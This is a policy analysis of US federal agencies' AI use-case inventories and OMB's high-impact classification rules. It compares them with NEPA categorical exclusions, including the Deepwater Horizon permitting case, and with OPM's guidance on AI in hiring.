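One inventory entry covered three uses of an AI that chooses tax returns for audit. The IRS developed it for research audits, and two other business units later adopted it for enforcement audits. GAO thought each use should have its own entry because each affects different taxpayers and could carry different risks. IRS officials disagreed because all three uses have a similar goal. OMB does let agencies streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

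GAO has the better argument because OMB defines a use case by its purpose, and research audits serve a different purpose from audits meant to catch noncompliance. An outsider who searched the inventory for this AI would find it but could easily miss two of its uses.

A system missing from an inventory can also appear on it years later. Of the uses on the IRS's June 2025 list, 43 began before August 2022 but did not appear on the internal inventory until 2023 or later. In November 2022, the IRS started work on a tool to identify possible insider threats among users of its systems, and it listed the tool in June 2025.

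### The Small Business Administration

The SBA published no inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, explains why for each year.

In 2021 the Small Business Administration (SBA) adopted a machine learning model to assess fraud risk in businesses' applications for pandemic loan forgiveness. The model automatically cleared applications that it rated low-risk. SBA officials, who had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer, believed that the agency had nothing to report for 2021 through 2023. The SBA was therefore almost certainly one of the three agencies that reported no AI in GAO's 2023 review.

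In 2024 the SBA introduced a central form for reporting AI and compiled an internal list of 21 uses. It promised on its website to publish an inventory by December. It didn't publish one, and officials later couldn't tell GAO why, or whether the agency had sent the list to OMB. The responsible staff had left, and there were no records of the key decisions.

The agency paused all its AI in March 2025 to review it against new executive orders. Officials said that by then it had paused or shut down the uses on the 2024 list, or had never deployed them. It published its first inventory on March 12, 2026, listing seven uses, all with 2025 start dates. The agency therefore seems never to have published the 21 earlier uses, even as retired entries.

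In September 2026, the SBA's inspector general pointed out that the new inventory did not include the Palantir pilot. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, and the managers who disagreed would need a written determination to support their view.

The SBA signed the Palantir contract in January 2026, after the December 22 deadline for sending 2025 inventories to OMB, so it could argue that the contract came too late to be listed. But the agency did not publish its inventory until March, and inventories have to include planned uses. The 2026 inventory will show whether timing explains the omission.

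By then the pilot had grown. In a July news release, SBA (2026) announced that it was formalizing the work, using Palantir's software to flag anomalies and generate leads for investigators. The agency said it had suspended more than 150,000 pandemic borrowers in five states over suspected fraud, which bars them from future small business and disaster loans. It also said it had referred more than 560,000 borrowers to the Treasury for collection. The release doesn't include the number of borrowers the software helped identify, but it shows the consequences borrowers can face when the agency suspects fraud.

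The inspector general made six recommendations, including a process for collecting AI uses from the whole agency and a better way to identify high-impact ones. FedScoop reported that the SBA agreed to all six. In May, the House Small Business Committee had unanimously approved a bill that would require the SBA to report to Congress on its AI every year.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

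Much less is known about AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Representative Gerry Connolly wrote to the heads of several departments, including Commerce, Education and Energy, to warn them about DOGE's use of AI and remind them that they must keep an inventory, according to The Jackpot's *Top Oversight Democrat Warns of DOGE AI Use in Federal Agencies*. His letters are evidence of concern in Congress but don't establish which tools DOGE used.

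GAO's IRS review shows how such a tool could be left out of the inventory. Treasury's chief information officer, who was also the DOGE official for the IRS, told auditors in May 2025 that he planned to use a new AI tool to modernize old code. He had not consulted the team that keeps the IRS inventory, which already listed two similar tools. GAO does not report that the new tool went unlisted, but if a DOGE official doesn't tell the inventory team about a tool, the team has to find out some other way.

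### Exemption or incapacity?

At the IRS and the SBA, lack of capacity explains more omissions than exemptions do. Nobody claimed that ID.me's biometric checks were secret, and the SBA missed its 2021 fraud model because it had asked only one office. Officials cited both confusion and secrecy as reasons for omitting the criminal investigation tools.

The timing of staff cuts, which are often blamed for poor inventories, matches only some of the problems. The IRS team that manages the inventory lost over three-quarters of its staff in early 2025, stopped its quality reviews and began to accept incomplete entries. The procurement office lost more than 40% of its staff that May and June. When Treasury and DOGE repeatedly asked the IRS to justify its contracts, research officials struggled to answer some questions because the people who knew the technical details had left.

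Most of the omissions predate the cuts. The criminal investigation tools were already missing under the 2024 instructions, and the SBA had already missed its promised December 2024 publication date when the new administration took office. The cuts made the omissions harder to find and correct.

Unclear instructions and vendors that didn't disclose their use of AI are more consistent with the dates. The IRS's 2025 policy covered all AI, but neither the policy nor the agency's requests for new entries mentioned contractors' tools or law enforcement. The agency published a clearer policy in February 2026. OMB has also told agencies to require vendors to disclose their use of AI when appropriate, which should prevent another case like ID.me if contracting staff enforce it.

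This conclusion is tentative because much of the evidence comes from interviews, and officials may find it easier to admit confusion than concealment. The evidence also covers only two agencies. At the Justice Department, the broad exception for sensitive law enforcement kept far more important systems off the list than any mistake GAO found at the IRS.

Contractors' tools and law enforcement tools are the most likely to be missing from an inventory. Many of the systems that can do the most harm to individuals belong to one or both of these groups, so an auditor with limited time should start with the contracts of an agency's investigative and fraud units.

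## What categorical exclusions did to environmental review

Once a system is on the inventory, the agency has to decide how closely to examine it. Agencies have sorted their AI uses by risk only since 2024, which is too short a time to show how well the sorting works. They have sorted projects by environmental risk for about half a century under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on January 1, 1970. The act requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they decide to build, fund or permit a project, but it doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option.

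### Three levels of review

An agency that expects a project to have significant effects must write an environmental impact statement. It publishes a draft that compares several alternatives, including doing nothing, and answers the public's comments in the final version. If the agency isn't sure whether the effects will be significant, it can write a shorter environmental assessment, which leads to either a finding of no significant impact or a full statement.

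The lightest level of environmental review is the categorical exclusion, which covers a class of actions that normally has no significant effect. GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) gives snow fences and nesting platforms for wild birds as two examples from the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the government's land.

Agencies write their own exclusions. For most of NEPA's history, an agency had to define a class of actions, show from experience that such actions were harmless, invite public comment, and get approval from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA. The evidence often came from old environmental assessments. Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues (2020) report in *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* that agencies typically argue a kind of project won't have a significant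 impact because many past assessments of similar projects found none.

CEQ's draft guidance of February 2010 asked agencies to include any physical, time or environmental limits in the definition of each categorical exclusion. An agency could limit an exclusion to one region if conditions varied across the country. The guidance, attached to the *Written Testimony of Nancy H. Sutley* (2010), CEQ's chair at the time, also called for periodic reviews of old exclusions.

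To use an exclusion, an official checks that the project fits the class and then looks for extraordinary circumstances, meaning anything about the project that could make a normally harmless action harmful. *The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander 2011), a report for Congress, gives endangered species and archaeological sites as typical examples. A snow fence fits the Bureau of Land Management's exclusion, but one across an ancient burial ground may need an environmental assessment.

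The work needed to apply a categorical exclusion varies by agency. Energy Department officials told GAO that an exclusion usually takes them a day or two. At the Forest Service the median is 105 days, and the agency has to ask the public about most excluded projects before going ahead.

Some actions are exempt from this review system altogether, so statistics on exclusions don't cover them. *The National Environmental Policy Act* (Hudson, 2023) describes how Congress exempted everything the Environmental Protection Agency does under the Clean Air Act and most of what it does under the Clean Water Act. Courts have added exemptions where another law already requires an equivalent environmental review.

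### How many reviews are exclusions

Nobody has an exact count of categorical exclusions. GAO found in 2014 that many agencies didn't routinely track exclusions or environmental assessments, so it relied on a CEQ estimate based on information from agencies. By that estimate, about 95% of reviews are exclusions, less than 5% are environmental assessments and less than 1% are full environmental impact statements. Agencies had to count their reviews for projects under the 2009 economic stimulus law, and those counts were consistent with the estimate.

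The Energy Department and the Forest Service keep good records of their exclusions, but officials at both told GAO that their systems leave out exclusions for routine work such as emergency planning. Their true exclusion rates are therefore probably higher than the recorded ones.

The Forest Service has the best-studied record. Fleischman and colleagues obtained data from its non-public planning database and counted every decision from 2005 to 2018. Hudson reports that three other researchers counted decisions from 2004 to 2020 and got nearly the same result. Ruple and Race (2020) report a much lower rate for the Bureau of Land Management in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*.

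| Reviews counted | Exclusions | Full statements | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies (CEQ's estimate) | About 95% | Under 1% | GAO |
| Energy Department, 2008–2012 (9,060) | 95% | 2.4%, including supplements | GAO |
| Forest Service, 2008–2012 (14,574) | 78% | 2% | GAO |
| Forest Service, 2005–2018 (33,976) | 82.3% | 1.9% | Fleischman and colleagues |
| Forest Service, 2004–2020 (41,194) | 81.2% | 2.1% | Hudson |
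| Bureau of Land Management | 63.1% | 0.4% | Ruple and Race |

The newest figures come from the Clean Air Task Force, a nonprofit that promotes zero-emission energy. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) uses the largest public collection of NEPA documents, which a government laboratory assembled for an AI permitting project. The collection holds more than 120,000 documents from 60,000 reviews, but the report's headline figure, that 91% of reviews were categorical exclusions, covers only the roughly 32,000 that involve energy. By the report's count, the Energy Department and the Bureau of Land Management supplied about 98% of those, and they are the only agencies whose exclusions the collection covers reasonably fully. The 91% is therefore a good measure only of how those two agencies handle energy projects.

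The Bureau of Land Management's categorical exclusion rate depends heavily on which reviews are counted. Zapatka and Landau put it at 87% for energy-related reviews, while Ruple and Race found 63.1% for the agency's reviews in general.

Ruple and Race also estimated the total number of reviews. Agencies publish about 513 draft and final impact statements a year. If those make up 1% of all reviews, the government does about 51,300 reviews a year, of which about 48,700 are exclusions. This estimate is very rough. Full statements make up less than 1% of reviews, which would make the true total larger, but counting the draft and final versions of the same statement separately makes the estimate too high. Their finding that only one decision in 450 ends in a lawsuit depends on the same total.

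### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, in nearly 5,000 feet of water. Eleven workers died and about 4.1 million barrels of oil entered the Gulf, the worst spill in US history. The Minerals Management Service, the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling, had approved the well without writing an environmental assessment of it.

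The agency had reviewed drilling in the region several times before. In April 2007 it completed two full impact statements, one for its national five-year leasing program and one for a series of lease sales in the western and central Gulf. That October it wrote an environmental assessment for the sale that included BP's tract and found no new significant impact.

After the sale, the agency relied on one categorical exclusion for BP's original and revised exploration plans in the spring of 2009 and on another for each of the four drilling permits that followed. It approved the last permit on April 15, 2010, the same day BP applied for it and five days before the explosion.

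The exclusion for exploration plans, which the agency wrote in the 1980s, covered the whole central and western Gulf. Its exceptions included "relatively untested deepwater" and "new or unusual technology," but it did not specify how deep or how untested the water had to be. By 2010 the exclusion was out of date. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010), companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water by 1986, and 3,754 by 2010. Drilling technology had also changed substantially in the 1990s.

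The exclusion for drilling permits applied to any well described in an approved exploration plan. Once the agency had excluded the plan, it could exclude the permits as well.

In both cases the agency relied on the 2007 documents for its analysis of oil spills, and those documents assumed fairly small ones. The statement for the five-year program assumed that a large spill from a platform would likely be 1,500 barrels and, as Alexander points out, didn't consider the effects of a larger one. The statement for the lease sales considered spills of more than 10,000 barrels but concluded that oil from a deepwater spill would break down on its way to shore and do minimal harm. The agency based its spill probabilities on accidents in US waters, so it left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months after a blowout in 1979.

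The agency had a much larger number in its own files. BP's exploration plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, while the government later estimated that the actual leak peaked at 62,000. Staff in one office compared BP's figure with the company's claim that it could handle a spill of 300,000 barrels a day, but neither number went into the environmental review. The staff who did that review looked for fixed features such as marine sanctuaries and shipwrecks, and did not analyze spills because the earlier statements had done so.

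They also had little time for a careful environmental assessment, because the offshore drilling law gave the agency 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. BP was lobbying to expand the exemptions 11 days before the explosion, according to a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Exempted BP's Gulf Drilling From Environmental Impact Study* (2010).

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) published its review in August 2010. It accepted the agency's general method of writing broad statements first and narrower reviews later. But it criticized the agency for not carrying information from one stage to the next, and for having an exclusion process with no place for details of possible oil spills. Because of the lawsuits over the spill, CEQ chose not to judge whether any particular analysis was adequate. CEQ also wasn't a neutral reviewer, since it had certified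 the exclusion as lawful in the 1980s.

Alexander concluded that the agency appeared to have followed its own procedure. No court had ruled on whether the procedure was legal, or whether one of the exceptions should have applied to this well. The same plan would probably have received closer review in the eastern Gulf, which the exclusion did not cover.

In June 2010, after the spill, the agency began requiring drilling companies to submit blowout and worst-case scenarios, and withdrew parts of a 2008 notice that had limited how much they had to submit. It stopped using the exclusion while reviewing it, and expected to write environmental assessments for deepwater exploration plans for the foreseeable future. The administration asked Congress to lengthen the 30-day limit. The Council on Environmental Quality used its guidance on exclusions, drafted before the spill, to pass the lessons on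 to other agencies.

The industry law firm Akin Gump, in *CEQ Announces Expansion of NEPA Review for Oil and Gas Drilling*, complained that the administration's approach to NEPA had put "unnecessary and redundant obstacles" in the way of projects. The firm was right that there was repetition, since the agency had already written two full statements and an assessment that covered this tract. An environmental assessment of the well might well have repeated the 1,500-barrel assumption and reached the same conclusion, so it is far from certain that the exclusions caused the disaster. But the exclusions removed the last occasions on which the agency would have had to compare BP's figure of 162,000 barrels a day with its own forecast.

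### What a high exclusion rate can mean

Most federal actions are minor, so a 95% exclusion rate is not evidence that agencies are avoiding review. At the Forest Service, 38% of decisions involve special-use permits, such as those for private cabins, hiking guides and public events, and 95% of those qualify for an exclusion. The agency takes a median of 882 days to complete a full impact statement. The Energy Department paid contractors a median of $1.4 million for each one between 2003 and 2012. An agency that spent that much time and money on cabin permits would have less for reviewing timber sales and mines.

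Some direct evidence also suggests that the sorting works. Zapatka and Landau compared solar projects by generating capacity and found that larger ones were more likely to get fuller reviews. Where very large projects appeared among the exclusions, the agency was approving something small, such as a minor change to a big solar plant.

The rate counts a snow fence and a deepwater well equally. If agencies wrongly excluded one project in every thousand, about 49 projects a year would miss a review they needed, based on Ruple and Race's estimate. Correcting all of these errors would lower the 95% rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The rate would therefore be nearly the same whether an agency excluded only trivial projects or also a few dangerous ones.

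An exclusion can let dangerous projects through if the class is too broad, as in the Gulf, where one exclusion covered both shallow and very deep wells. In another example, the Bush administration introduced new exclusions for the Forest Service in the early 2000s. Opponents challenged 48 excluded projects in court in 2007, and courts invalidated some of the exclusions. Fleischman and colleagues think those rulings may explain a sharp fall in the number of exclusions the next year.

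The check for extraordinary circumstances can also be too narrow. The Gulf reviewers checked what the drilling might disturb but not what might happen if the well failed. Where agencies don't publish their exclusions, outsiders can't look for either kind of mistake. Zapatka and Landau recommend that every agency publish each decision to use an exclusion. They also point out that even a full count would not show whether officials made those decisions well.

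Lawsuit rates don't settle the question either. Opponents sued over fewer than 1% of the Forest Service's excluded projects, compared with 12% of its projects with full statements. That may be because excluded projects are harmless, or because opponents never heard about some of them. The risk of a lawsuit may also affect the choice of review. In one survey that Fleischman and colleagues cite, leaders of Forest Service review teams said they chose between an assessment and a full statement mainly by the risk of controversy and litigation, not by the likely effects.

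### The 2023 amendments and the 2025 withdrawal of the rules

Congress amended NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023. Agencies now have one year to finish an environmental assessment, and normally two for a full environmental impact statement. The act limits assessments to 75 pages and statements to 150, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex. The average length of energy-related statements has since fallen from 317 pages to 269, by Zapatka and Landau's count, but 35% still exceed 300.

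These limits don't affect most projects, because most already have exclusions. An agency can now also adopt an exclusion that another agency established, which may matter more in the long run. The experience behind that exclusion may come from work in other places or at another scale. Adopting an exclusion saves an agency from proving again that office renovations are harmless, but it's riskier for construction, where the effects depend on the site.

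On April 11, 2025, CEQ withdrew the government-wide NEPA rules that it first issued in 1978. Those rules defined a categorical exclusion as a class of actions without significant effects "individually or cumulatively," and required every agency to provide for extraordinary circumstances. They were also the basis for CEQ's review of new exclusions. NEPA still applies, but each agency's own procedures now determine how carefully it checks for unusual cases.

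Zapatka and Landau write that agencies have since loosened their requirements for public and tribal input, and for creating and applying exclusions, to speed up reviews. The Clean Air Task Force opposes these changes, although it also wants faster permits for clean energy. Its data run only through 2025, so it is too early to tell from them whether agencies are excluding projects they would once have assessed. The older statistics describe a system with central rules and may not reflect current practice.

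### What carries over to AI

Under NEPA, a project that fits no exclusion must have at least an environmental assessment. The AI rules have the opposite default, because a use that fits none of the 15 presumed high-impact categories needs no safeguards unless an official decides that it meets the general definition of high-impact AI. If officials overlook a new kind of AI use, it therefore goes without safeguards by default.

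The check for extraordinary circumstances would transfer easily to AI inventories. OMB's 20 common uses are the closest thing in the AI rules to a list of exclusions, and the list has a similar exception for high-impact uses. But while a NEPA official checks each project before applying an exclusion, an agency certifies a common use once a year for the whole agency, and doesn't have to ask whether any office has begun to rely on it in decisions about individuals.

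Agencies also have much less experience with AI to draw on. The Forest Service can justify an exclusion with a long series of assessments, each with a published finding. Agencies have been writing AI impact assessments for only a couple of years and don't have to publish them, so an outsider can't tell whether a given class of tools has usually proved harmless.

The Gulf case shows the risk of relying on experience, even where there is plenty of it. The wording of the exclusion stayed the same for more than 20 years while the wells got deeper. An AI exemption could become outdated much faster, because a vendor can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the tool's purpose, which is what defines an inventory entry.

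The public could comment on a new environmental exclusion before it took effect, but the AI rules have no real equivalent. OMB circulated its list of common uses inside government, so a disability group, for example, had no chance to object to the item that covers interviews. OMB could put the next list out for public comment without a change in the law. This would take some time, but the comments would come from people who know how agencies use the tools.

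The AI inventory is better than NEPA in one respect. The 2025 inventory records how many presumed high-impact uses agencies decided were not high-impact, while many agencies have never counted their categorical exclusions.

Court review is the hardest part to copy. An opponent can sue over an environmental exclusion under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the agency must be able to explain why no extraordinary circumstance applied. This risk gives agencies a reason to keep good records even for projects that nobody challenges. M-25-21 is an OMB instruction to agencies, and a member of the public would probably struggle to get a court to enforce it. Someone who loses a benefit can still challenge that loss, but may have no way of learning that AI played a part.

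## Checking which systems are classed as high-impact

The high-impact label determines whether the minimum practices apply to a system an agency has listed. The label depends mainly on how much a decision relies on the AI's output. Outsiders can't watch officials make these decisions, so they have to check the label by looking for signs of how staff use the tool.

### What OMB changed in 2025

In 2024, OMB referred both to AI that can "control or significantly influence" outcomes and to AI that is "the principal basis" for them, for different purposes. Brookings describes the 2025 change as a move from the first phrase to the second, which makes the new test sound much narrower than the old one.

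In M-24-10, OMB defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, opportunities or access to services. It defined safety-impacting AI similarly. OMB also listed uses for each category, such as screening job applicants or diagnosing patients, that it presumed to meet these definitions. The test for listed uses was wider. If AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of a listed activity, the agency had to apply the safeguards unless its chief AI officer found that the use did not meet the definition.

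In M-25-21, OMB kept the principal-basis definition, merged the lists into 15 categories and narrowed the presumption to AI in those categories "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action." An agency therefore asks the same question twice, to decide whether the presumption applies and whether it can set the presumption aside. Read literally, this means the presumption has almost no effect. An investigative agency that thinks its face recognition tool only produces leads could conclude that OMB never presumed the tool to be high-impact, and that nobody needs to write a determination.

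Agencies don't seem to read the memo as requiring a use to be a principal basis for a decision before it is presumed high-impact. They reported 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and FedScoop found that many gave the lack of a principal basis as their reason. That reason would make no sense if the presumption already required a principal basis. An agency could still adopt that literal reading, though.

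The list also got shorter. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) points out that OMB dropped election systems and a wide range of education uses. Other uses missing from the 2025 list include tenant screening, child custody recommendations, emotion detection and decisions about who faces a financial audit. The 2024 list clearly covered the Internal Revenue Service's AI for choosing tax returns to audit, but no 2025 category mentions audits. Unless an official applies the general definition to such a tool, the minimum practices don't apply to it, and there is no determination for an outsider to request.

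OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to public comments on the draft of M-24-10, explains why it uses lists. Some commenters thought the definitions could cover harmless uses. Others wanted an exhaustive list of consequential decisions, or several tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB answered that agencies' missions were too varied for a complete list and that risk depends heavily on context. When choosing additions, it considered whether a federal agency was likely to do the activity and whether the use was specific enough for safeguards to work. Some of the 2025 cuts fit that reasoning, since federal agencies seldom run elections or discipline students.

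Friedler and Selbst conclude that both memos cover largely the same set of AI. Friedler worked on the 2024 memo, so she has some stake in its survival, but the definitions support their conclusion. Criticism of the principal-basis test predates the current administration, and EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* objected to it in the 2024 version. The Biden White House's 2022 white paper, Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, used a much lower threshold, covering systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights or access to services.

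### Human oversight and the principal basis

M-25-21 makes two statements about human involvement that seem to conflict. In the main text, OMB writes that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight." In a footnote to the sentence before that one, it adds that AI can be part of the process for making a decision in a high-impact category without being high-impact, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision.

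The statements are compatible. An official who signs a decision may have simply approved what the AI produced, or may have had enough other information to decide, so neither the signature nor the use of AI settles whether a system is high-impact. But OMB doesn't explain how to measure an official's reliance on AI, and it gives no examples of tools just inside or just outside the definition, so an agency can cite whichever statement supports the classification it prefers.

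Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies have often concluded that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly. This misreads OMB's phrase "a principal basis," which allows a decision to have more than one. An AI recommendation can be one of them even when a person makes the final decision.

Elsewhere in the memo, OMB describes the risks of AI more broadly. They include AI that "merely informs" a decision, AI that silently declines to act, and staff who don't know how far the AI has influenced them. None of these is enough to make a use high-impact. This gap matters most for tools that sort a queue. If a model puts a tip about a threat near the bottom and nobody reads it for a month, the AI has largely determined what happened, but no official has made a decision based on its output.

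### Who signs a determination and who sees it

To treat a presumed high-impact use as an ordinary one, an agency needs a written determination. OMB relaxed most of the procedure in 2025.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision | An "appropriate agency official," who notifies the chief AI officer |
| What the decision requires | A documented risk assessment of the system in its context | Written documentation |
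| When OMB learns of it | Within 30 days | On request, according to the main text |
| Later checks | The agency certifies every determination each year | The chief AI officer may reopen a determination at any time |
| What the agency publishes | A summary and justification of each determination | The same |

The 2025 rules are inconsistent about whether agencies must report determinations to OMB. A table of actions at the end of M-25-21 requires agencies to report them directly to OMB at least once a year. But the table cites a paragraph that covers only waivers, so the entry may be a drafting error. An agency could reasonably follow either the table or the paragraph, so OMB may not have a full set of determinations.

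One argument for letting a program official decide is that the official usually knows better than a chief AI officer how staff use the tool. OMB also wants officials at the lowest appropriate level to take responsibility for risk. But the program official may have asked for the tool, and may have to do extra work if it is classed as high-impact. The chief AI officer can overrule the decision, but has less reason to examine it closely than when such decisions needed the officer's approval.

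Agencies apply these rules through different procedures. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* examined about 20 compliance plans from 2025. The Energy Department had set up a working group that wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. The Transportation Department has a review committee that advises its chief AI officer, and a database for tracking determinations. The Labor Department uses an impact assessment form.

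Even with a detailed procedure, an agency may not clearly publish how it classed a system. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Labor's inventory gave no risk levels until the department updated it in April 2026. When FedScoop checked after the April 3 deadline, the Department of Transportation had not posted an update. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, published an inventory with no risk levels.

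### How far the share has fallen

Agencies flagged 351 uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, or 16.5% of the inventory. In 2025 they flagged 445 uses as high-impact, but this was a smaller share of the inventory, at 12.3%.

Part of the fall comes from NASA, whose newly reported research entries made the whole inventory larger but added at most one high-impact use.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
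|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 351 of 2,133 (16.5%) | 445 of 3,611 (12.3%) |
| Without NASA's entries | 351 of 2,115 (16.6%) | 444 of 3,186 (13.9%) |

Without NASA, the fall is less than three points, so NASA accounts for at least a third of the overall fall. The 2024 figure in the bottom row assumes that NASA flagged none of its 18 uses that year. If it flagged all of them, the fall without NASA would be less than two points.

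The determinations could account for the rest of the fall. The 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact and then ruled out make up about 3.5% of the inventory excluding NASA, which is more than the remaining fall. But chief AI officers could also rule uses out in 2024, and the separate category for these uses was new in 2025, so it isn't clear how many of the 110 would have gone without the label under the old rules.

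Agencies set aside the presumption fairly often, in about one presumed use in five if all 445 accepted uses belonged to a presumed category. The rate is higher if some of the 445 were labeled high-impact under the general definition instead.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both inventories under the same agency and name to see whether their labels had changed. Of these, 207 were labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. Agencies kept the high-impact label on 175 of them (85%) and dropped it from 32. They added it to eight others, including tools for health care billing and diagnosis.

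Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a test that works badly for sorting tools like the FBI's. The 2024 definitions already included the phrase "principal basis", so these agencies had either changed their minds about the same question or had originally applied the label because of the wider wording that introduced the 2024 lists.

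The 85% retention rate is good evidence that agencies did not use the new memo to remove labels on a large scale, but it covers only the 207 matched uses, about three-fifths of those that agencies flagged in 2024. It is weaker evidence about new systems, because the matching leaves out 262 of the 445 high-impact uses in 2025, which had no counterpart under the same name the year before.

Agencies applied the label to roughly one in ten of the unmatched entries, compared with about one in six of the matched ones. NASA's research explains some of the difference, and many new entries may be low-risk office tools. But a reader who looks only for downgrades will miss most of the 110 determinations. At most 32 of them can be downgrades that Brookings identified, and the other 78 or more concern uses that had no match or carried no risk label in 2024.

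### The health department, the EPA and the Energy Department

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists more AI uses than any other agency and has one of the lowest shares of high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that only two of its nearly 450 entries have the label, and that the department demoted several systems it had earlier judged could significantly affect the public. One of the two, FedScoop reports, is a planned system for checking the identities of adults who apply to sponsor unaccompanied migrant children.

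The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has more than half of the government's high-impact uses. The VA reported 166 health and medical uses in 2025, and HHS reported 89. The agencies' different work explains some of the difference in labels, because the VA runs a large hospital system while HHS mostly funds research, regulates and pays for care. But HHS also treats patients through the Indian Health Service and runs Medicare, and OMB's presumed high-impact categories include allocating care under public insurance and controlling health insurance costs. HHS's low count might be correct, but an auditor should ask for the reasoning behind each decision not to class a presumed high-impact use as high-impact.

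Other labels changed around the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices. FedScoop reported that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified an AI records management system as not high-impact. The Energy Department did the same for two entries at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Microsoft's Copilot for office software and Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants. According to FedScoop, these were the department's two deployed high-impact uses, so the change apparently left it with none in operation. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

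These changes may well have been right. None of the 15 categories mentions records management or office assistants, and someone may have been too cautious in applying the label. But the agencies may also have dropped the label so they could keep using the tools without completing the practices, which would fit the timing. It is hard to tell which explanation is correct because M-25-21 requires a written determination only for uses in the presumed categories, so an agency can remove a label it applied to any other use without recording why.

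Staff can use Copilot Studio to build an assistant that answers questions about the cafeteria or one that helps decide who gets access to a building. If the inventory has a single entry for the tool, its label can't be right for both uses. An agency that drops the high-impact label from a general-purpose tool should list each consequential use separately, as OMB's definition of a use case requires.

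Agencies also reach different results with similar tools. The only use the Labor Department classes as high-impact is software that removes personal information from text, which is arguably closer to records management than to a decision about anyone. The VA kept the high-impact label on 90 deployed uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and filled in all nine risk management fields for them. The SBA reported no high-impact uses, although its inspector general considered its Palantir pilot high-impact.

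### A hiring tool under both tests

Suppose an agency advertises a job and 400 people apply. An AI tool reads and summarizes every application, identifies the applicants who appear to lack the minimum qualifications, and recommends ten people for interview with a short reason for each. A human resources specialist reviews the results and signs the list.

Under the 2024 rules, the tool was presumed rights-impacting because pre-employment screening and hiring were on the list and the tool influenced who got an interview. The chief AI officer could have decided that its output was not a principal basis for the decision, but only after a documented risk assessment and with a report to OMB. If the tool kept the label, the agency had to tell applicants when AI led to a decision against them and let people opt out where practicable. As Friedler and Selbst point out, OMB removed both duties in 2025,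 so even a high-impact label no longer guarantees that a rejected applicant will learn that AI was involved.

Hiring is still on the 2025 list. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the personnel office's August 27 memo to agencies, covers almost exactly this case. OPM treats the tool as presumed high-impact, but concludes that its output is typically not a principal basis if an authorized official reviews the whole application package as well as the AI's summary and justifies the decision from the underlying record. The official's reasons must also cite specific evidence in the application, and the file must record the official's own conclusion.

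OPM says that human review doesn't by itself exempt a tool from being classed as high-impact. It argues that when an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the official, not the AI, has supplied the justification for the decision. If officials only ratify the AI's output, OPM says the agency must treat the tool as high-impact. The same applies if an official's written reason for rejecting someone only restates the AI's reason and the official hasn't checked it against the application.

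This is stricter than the reasoning Anex-Ries found in the inventories, where having a human decision-maker was often enough. OPM also requires agencies to check that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly, that applicants with disabilities can use the process, and that people found ineligible can ask for reconsideration. These duties apply whether or not the tool is high-impact. OPM consulted OMB, but the memo is not an official OMB determination, and each agency remains responsible for its own decision.

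OPM is less convincing on tools that score applicants. It says that a group of uses, including AI as the sole scoring instrument "with or without review" by a human official, is typically not high-impact if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers. The official may review how a score was reached "in summary form," and so could certify hundreds of scores after reading short explanations of them. If those scores decide who moves forward, the decision seems to rest on the AI's output.

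An agency that wants to classify a system as not high-impact can adapt the model wording in OPM's appendix. In it, the agency states the specific facts of the workflow that keep the AI from being a principal basis for a decision, and commits to revisiting the classification if an audit shows that the review isn't working as described. If filled in honestly, this would be much more useful than a bare statement that a human makes the final decision.

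### Do officials decide for themselves?

OPM thought agencies had been too cautious about AI in hiring. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr blames the incentives, because an employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misusing AI while other people benefit from the faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and a slow process can leave an applicant without the job and a manager with an empty post. Starr's example of an acceptable tool highlights the relevant lines of a résumé for an official who then considers the whole application.

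That example is easy to accept, but the hiring tool above also suggests a conclusion. Anex-Ries called applicant evaluation the memo's "most striking example" of a use that could escape safeguards, because summaries and recommendations are likely to strongly influence who gets the job.

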